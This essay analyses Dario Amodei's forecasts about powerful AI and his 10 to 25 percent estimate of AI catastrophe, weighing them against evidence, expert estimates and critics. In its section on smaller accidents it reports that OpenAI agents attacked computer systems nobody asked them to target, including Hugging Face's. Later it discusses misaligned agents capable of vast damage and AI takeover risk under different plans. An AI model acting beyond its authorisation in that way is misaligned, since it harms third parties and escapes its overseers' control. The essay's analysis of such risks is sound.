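Part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI is being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and there is a strong case that AI has reached that level in mathematics. One of his examples was proving unsolved theorems, which AI now clearly does. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) took the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most often and counted 32 resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can take more searching than insight, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

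The evidence from biology is less clear. Amodei had said he was unsure AI would master work like the discovery of CRISPR. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. But CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quoted a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen who called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Nobody yet knew what the system did. Even if Anthropic's account is right, one discovery doesn't show that AI exceeds Nobel winners across biology.

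Amodei also requires powerful AI to finish tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own. The best models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a working week and have checkable answers. They do worse on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

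METR found the same weakness when it had models design new tests of AI ability. Its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are direct evidence against full automation of AI research, since that research includes deciding what is worth testing.

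Amodei told Patel in February that scores on a standard computer-use benchmark had risen from about 15 percent to 65 to 70 percent in 15 months. He said models still had to become more reliable before companies would depend on them, and powerful AI as he defines it must be more skilled than the most capable humans. Robots and laboratory equipment matter less here, because Greenblatt's test covers only remote work.

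The remaining properties concern speed and numbers. According to METR's time-horizon page, AI agents typically work at several times human speed on tasks they complete, below the 10 to 100 times in Amodei's definition. He expected data centers to be large enough to run millions of copies by about 2027. Agents can already collaborate on well-defined problems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The company Axiom Math used dozens of agents to check the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. In both cases, people chose the goal and software could check every step.

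### What people still disagree about

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, did as badly as the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed that by July. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as Amodei appears to be when his forecasts are compared with Greenblatt's milestones. On this record, company leaders were a better guide than superforecasters, though even a slightly optimistic forecast can set a date too early.

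The main dispute is whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to work that needs judgment. Amodei told Patel that he already saw substantial carry-over, which is why he is almost sure that AI will be able to do such work. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead see a "growing chasm" between the two. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think how fast people and organizations change will determine when its effects arrive. The chasm matters both for Amodei's forecasts about jobs and for whether powerful AI exists, but the argument about the speed of change bears more on the job forecasts, since Greenblatt's criteria concern what AI can do and not how widely companies use it.

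The researcher Ege Erdil expects the technology itself to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel used to hold a view closer to Erdil's, that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel revised that forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Even this much earlier forecast doesn't support Anthropic's date, because AI that matched the best researchers in late 2028 would arrive well over a year after Greenblatt's cut-off.

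### Amodei's own reading, and the slowdown

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that the technology had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He said of the country of geniuses, "We don't have that now." His tone had changed by September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. METR's assessment supports his claim that progress has accelerated and, less certainly, his explanation for it. But METR dates the acceleration earlier, to late 2025, and thinks factors other than AI contributed to it at first.

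Amodei concluded that companies should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

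These steps barely affect the forecast. The AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, Amodei can't fairly blame the delay. If governments or the whole industry adopted the much larger slowdown he is asking for, he would have a better excuse, but nobody could tell whether his original date would have been right.

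## What does a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe mean, and can it be checked?

Amodei's best-known number is his estimate of the risk from AI. AI researchers call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". He gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023 and a figure of 25 percent in 2025. He didn't describe either as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, though journalists have often reported them that way.

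### Where the numbers come from

The range comes from a podcast interview released on 6 October 2023, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*. Amodei put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at perhaps 10 to 25 percent, and the chance of everything going fine at 75 to 90 percent. According to CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, he was worried about both AI malfunctioning and people misusing it. His estimate therefore covers disasters that people deliberately cause with AI, and it could also cover a collapse that most of humanity survives.

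Amodei gave the flat 25 percent figure on 17 September 2025 at a Washington summit run by the news site Axios. When Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked for his p(doom), Amodei replied "I really hate that term", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* describes the dangers under discussion as AI that breaks its makers' rules, threats to national security and lost jobs.

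There is only weak evidence that Amodei grew more worried between the two interviews. His range already went up to 25 percent, and Axios noted that he had used that figure before. The event also became vaguer. Mass unemployment might count as things going really badly without threatening civilization, and a broader event should get a higher probability even if the world hasn't changed. In June 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg returned to the old range in *Inside Anthropic* (2026), asking him about his "10 to 25% chance of civilizational collapse", and he didn't dispute the number or the description.

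NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* misreported the range as early as 2023, giving it as a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity", which keeps only the top of the range and substitutes a much worse event. Axios explained the 2025 figure as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and Windows Central wrote of AI "dooming us all". Amodei's own answer was about things going badly, but the journalists have some excuse, because VandeHei had asked him for a p(doom) and some people use that term to mean extinction.

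### What the estimate leaves open

Even with the right wording, it is hard to say which outcomes would count as a catastrophe. Amodei's chances of good and bad outcomes add up to 100 percent both times, so they don't allow for a mixed result. If AI cured several major diseases but also put a third of office workers out of a job for a decade, the result would be neither everything going fine nor a catastrophe on the scale of civilization.

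He also gave no time limit. A 25 percent chance of disaster by 2035 is far more urgent than the same chance by 2100.

Amodei also did not say whether his estimate assumes that somebody builds powerful AI. If it does, the overall risk is the chance of powerful AI multiplied by the chance of catastrophe once it exists, ignoring any disasters that weaker AI might cause. This makes little difference for Amodei, who gives powerful AI a 90 percent chance within ten years, because 90 percent of 25 percent is 22.5 percent. Someone who accepted his 25 percent but thought powerful AI only 40 percent likely would get 10 percent.

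Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a more specific estimate in September 2026. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company with a public post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He called the risk from existing models low, according to GDN Online, but worried that AI might soon improve itself enough to threaten humanity.

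| Estimate | Event | Time limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | None given | 10 to 25 percent |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25 percent |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10 percent |

Hubinger's estimate is probably more alarming than Amodei's, even though the number looks lower. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 percent. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so Hubinger's estimate for catastrophe in general must be at least as high. But "over 10 percent" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11 percent or 60 percent.

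An older point of comparison is a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. Longterm Wiki's *Misaligned Catastrophe* describes these as estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, though its one-line summary is weak evidence of what the survey asked. The mean is nearly three times the median, so a minority must have given very high numbers, and 14.4 percent isn't what a typical researcher believed. The survey is also dated, since the respondents had not seen the AI agents of 2026.

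Estimates from prominent individuals vary even more widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". If so, the difference between 20 and 25 percent means little. The top of Amodei's range is two and a half times the bottom, and a range that wide is a reasonable way to express a guess.

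### Why experience barely tests it

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent over 20 years, spread evenly at 1.25 percentage points a year. If the first year passes without a catastrophe, 23.75 points of risk remain. The chance of getting through that year was 98.75 percent, so the new estimate is 23.75/98.75, or about 24 percent. After five years without a catastrophe it would be 20 percent, and after ten about 14 percent.

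Under the same assumptions, a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about who was right. One such year puts a skeptic who thinks the risk is zero ahead of someone who gives 25 percent by log2(1/0.9875), or about 0.02 bits. All 20 years together give a lead of log2(1/0.75), or about 0.4 bits. Amodei's missed forecast about merged code at Anthropic lowered his score by about 1.2 bits under the assumptions used earlier, so we would learn more about his judgment from that one small forecast than from two decades without a catastrophe.

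Assuming the risk is spread evenly over the years also favors the skeptic. If nearly all the danger comes after powerful AI arrives, years without a catastrophe before then are almost no evidence against the estimate. A catastrophe might also leave nobody able to check the estimate.

Smaller accidents are more informative. Amodei changed his policy views in 2026 partly because of an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but people who had thought such behavior unlikely had good reason to raise their estimates. They would have reason to lower them if capable agents behaved well for a long time. Neither kind of evidence could show whether 25 percent was right or wrong.

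### Why he rejects a fixed probability

In November 2026 Amodei objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he wrote that it can be very small with the right choices. The risk of misuse depends on a model's safeguards and how well its developers test them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong.

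If he is right, a single number is an average over the different things people might do. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, which needs the most political will, and 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Suppose only these two plans were possible. Someone who thought Plan A about 74 percent likely would put the overall risk at about 25 percent, because 0.74 × 7 + 0.26 × 75 is about 25. Someone who thought the two equally likely would put it at 41 percent. These two people could agree on the risk under each plan and still reach different overall estimates because they disagree about politics.

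Amodei's number is harder to interpret because we don't know how much good behavior he assumed. It would be clearer if he gave one probability with the speed limits he wants and another without them. In September he wrote that spending an extra year or two on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk, but he didn't say by how much.

His view is also hard to check, because if catastrophe never comes, he can say, perhaps correctly, that the warnings worked. Warnings about epidemics and financial crises have the same problem, but those events have happened often enough for people to compare places that took precautions with places that didn't.

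### The warning that falls due in 2027

One of Amodei's warnings does have a date. On 12 September 2026 he wrote that he was worried a group of misaligned AI agents (agents pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) could, within 6 to 12 months, be capable of doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was imagining agents about as misaligned as those in the OpenAI incident but considerably more capable. The window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

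This prediction is much easier to check than the 25 percent figure because it has a deadline and a rough size. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) sets it beside an uncheckable warning from Coxon, who expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" in six months to a year.

Amodei's wording still makes his prediction hard to disprove. He said what the agents could be capable of, and they might have the ability but never use it, because safeguards held or developers had fixed the misalignment. If damage on that scale happens by the deadline, he was clearly right to worry. If it doesn't, somebody would have to judge whether the best agents of September 2027 could have caused it, probably from tests in a controlled setting. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to judge that for its models, but not for every company's.

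"Could" also commits him to very little. Redwood Research took it to mean 25 percent for an earlier forecast. On that reading, if the prediction clearly failed, a skeptic who had said 5 percent would outscore him by only log2(0.95/0.75), or about 0.3 bits.

### Is it marketing?

Some critics think Anthropic talks about disaster because doing so makes the company's products sound powerful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's post as a "calculated dose of fear marketing", since it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Fortune (2026) made a milder version of the argument in January. It called *The Adolescence of Technology* as much a marketing message as a prophecy, because the steps Anthropic takes against catastrophe also make its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers want.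 But Fortune didn't think Amodei was insincere.

Amodei has answered the charge mainly about his warnings on jobs. He told Chang that "the idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing", and that people circulate three-second clips of him without the remedies he proposes. On catastrophe, there are better arguments in his favor than that retort. He was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Coxon, who had just quit and was attacking the company, still said that its staff believe in the danger and that "this is not a marketing stunt", according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* Fear can also be bad for business, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said that Hubinger's post could complicate the share sale.

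Still, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei in August as saying that honesty about risks is no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and may be better. So his incentives are mixed, as they are when he describes how fast AI is progressing, which is a reason to look for estimates from people who don't run AI companies. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, for a narrower event, suggests that Amodei's number isn't high by the standards of worried experts, though they could all be wrong.

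### Why build it, then?

Chang put the other common objection to Amodei, that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. Amodei agreed that "25% is too high" and said the goal was to make it much lower. He compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but can't guarantee that it will never crash.

The airline comparison leaves out that passengers choose whether to fly, whereas everyone would be exposed to a catastrophe caused by AI. It also leaves out that a leading AI company can push its competitors to go faster, whereas a safe airline doesn't make other airlines more dangerous. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead also accelerates the field.

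His fuller defense is that other companies and countries would build AI anyway. If Anthropic stayed out, he argues, the world would lose some of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. By competing, Anthropic can develop safety methods for others to copy and make careful behavior an advantage in hiring and sales. He has also said the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. According to the published summary of a longer version of the Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he thinks Anthropic lowers the chance of collapse more than it raises it.

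The argument depends on that last claim, which can't be tested with the 25 percent figure alone. Suppose the risk is 25 percent with Anthropic in the race. If it would have been 30 percent without the company, Amodei is right to build AI, even though the remaining danger is appalling. If it would have been 20 percent, because everyone would have moved more slowly, he is wrong. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so the best available evidence is whether competitors really adopt its safety practices and how much its models speed them up.
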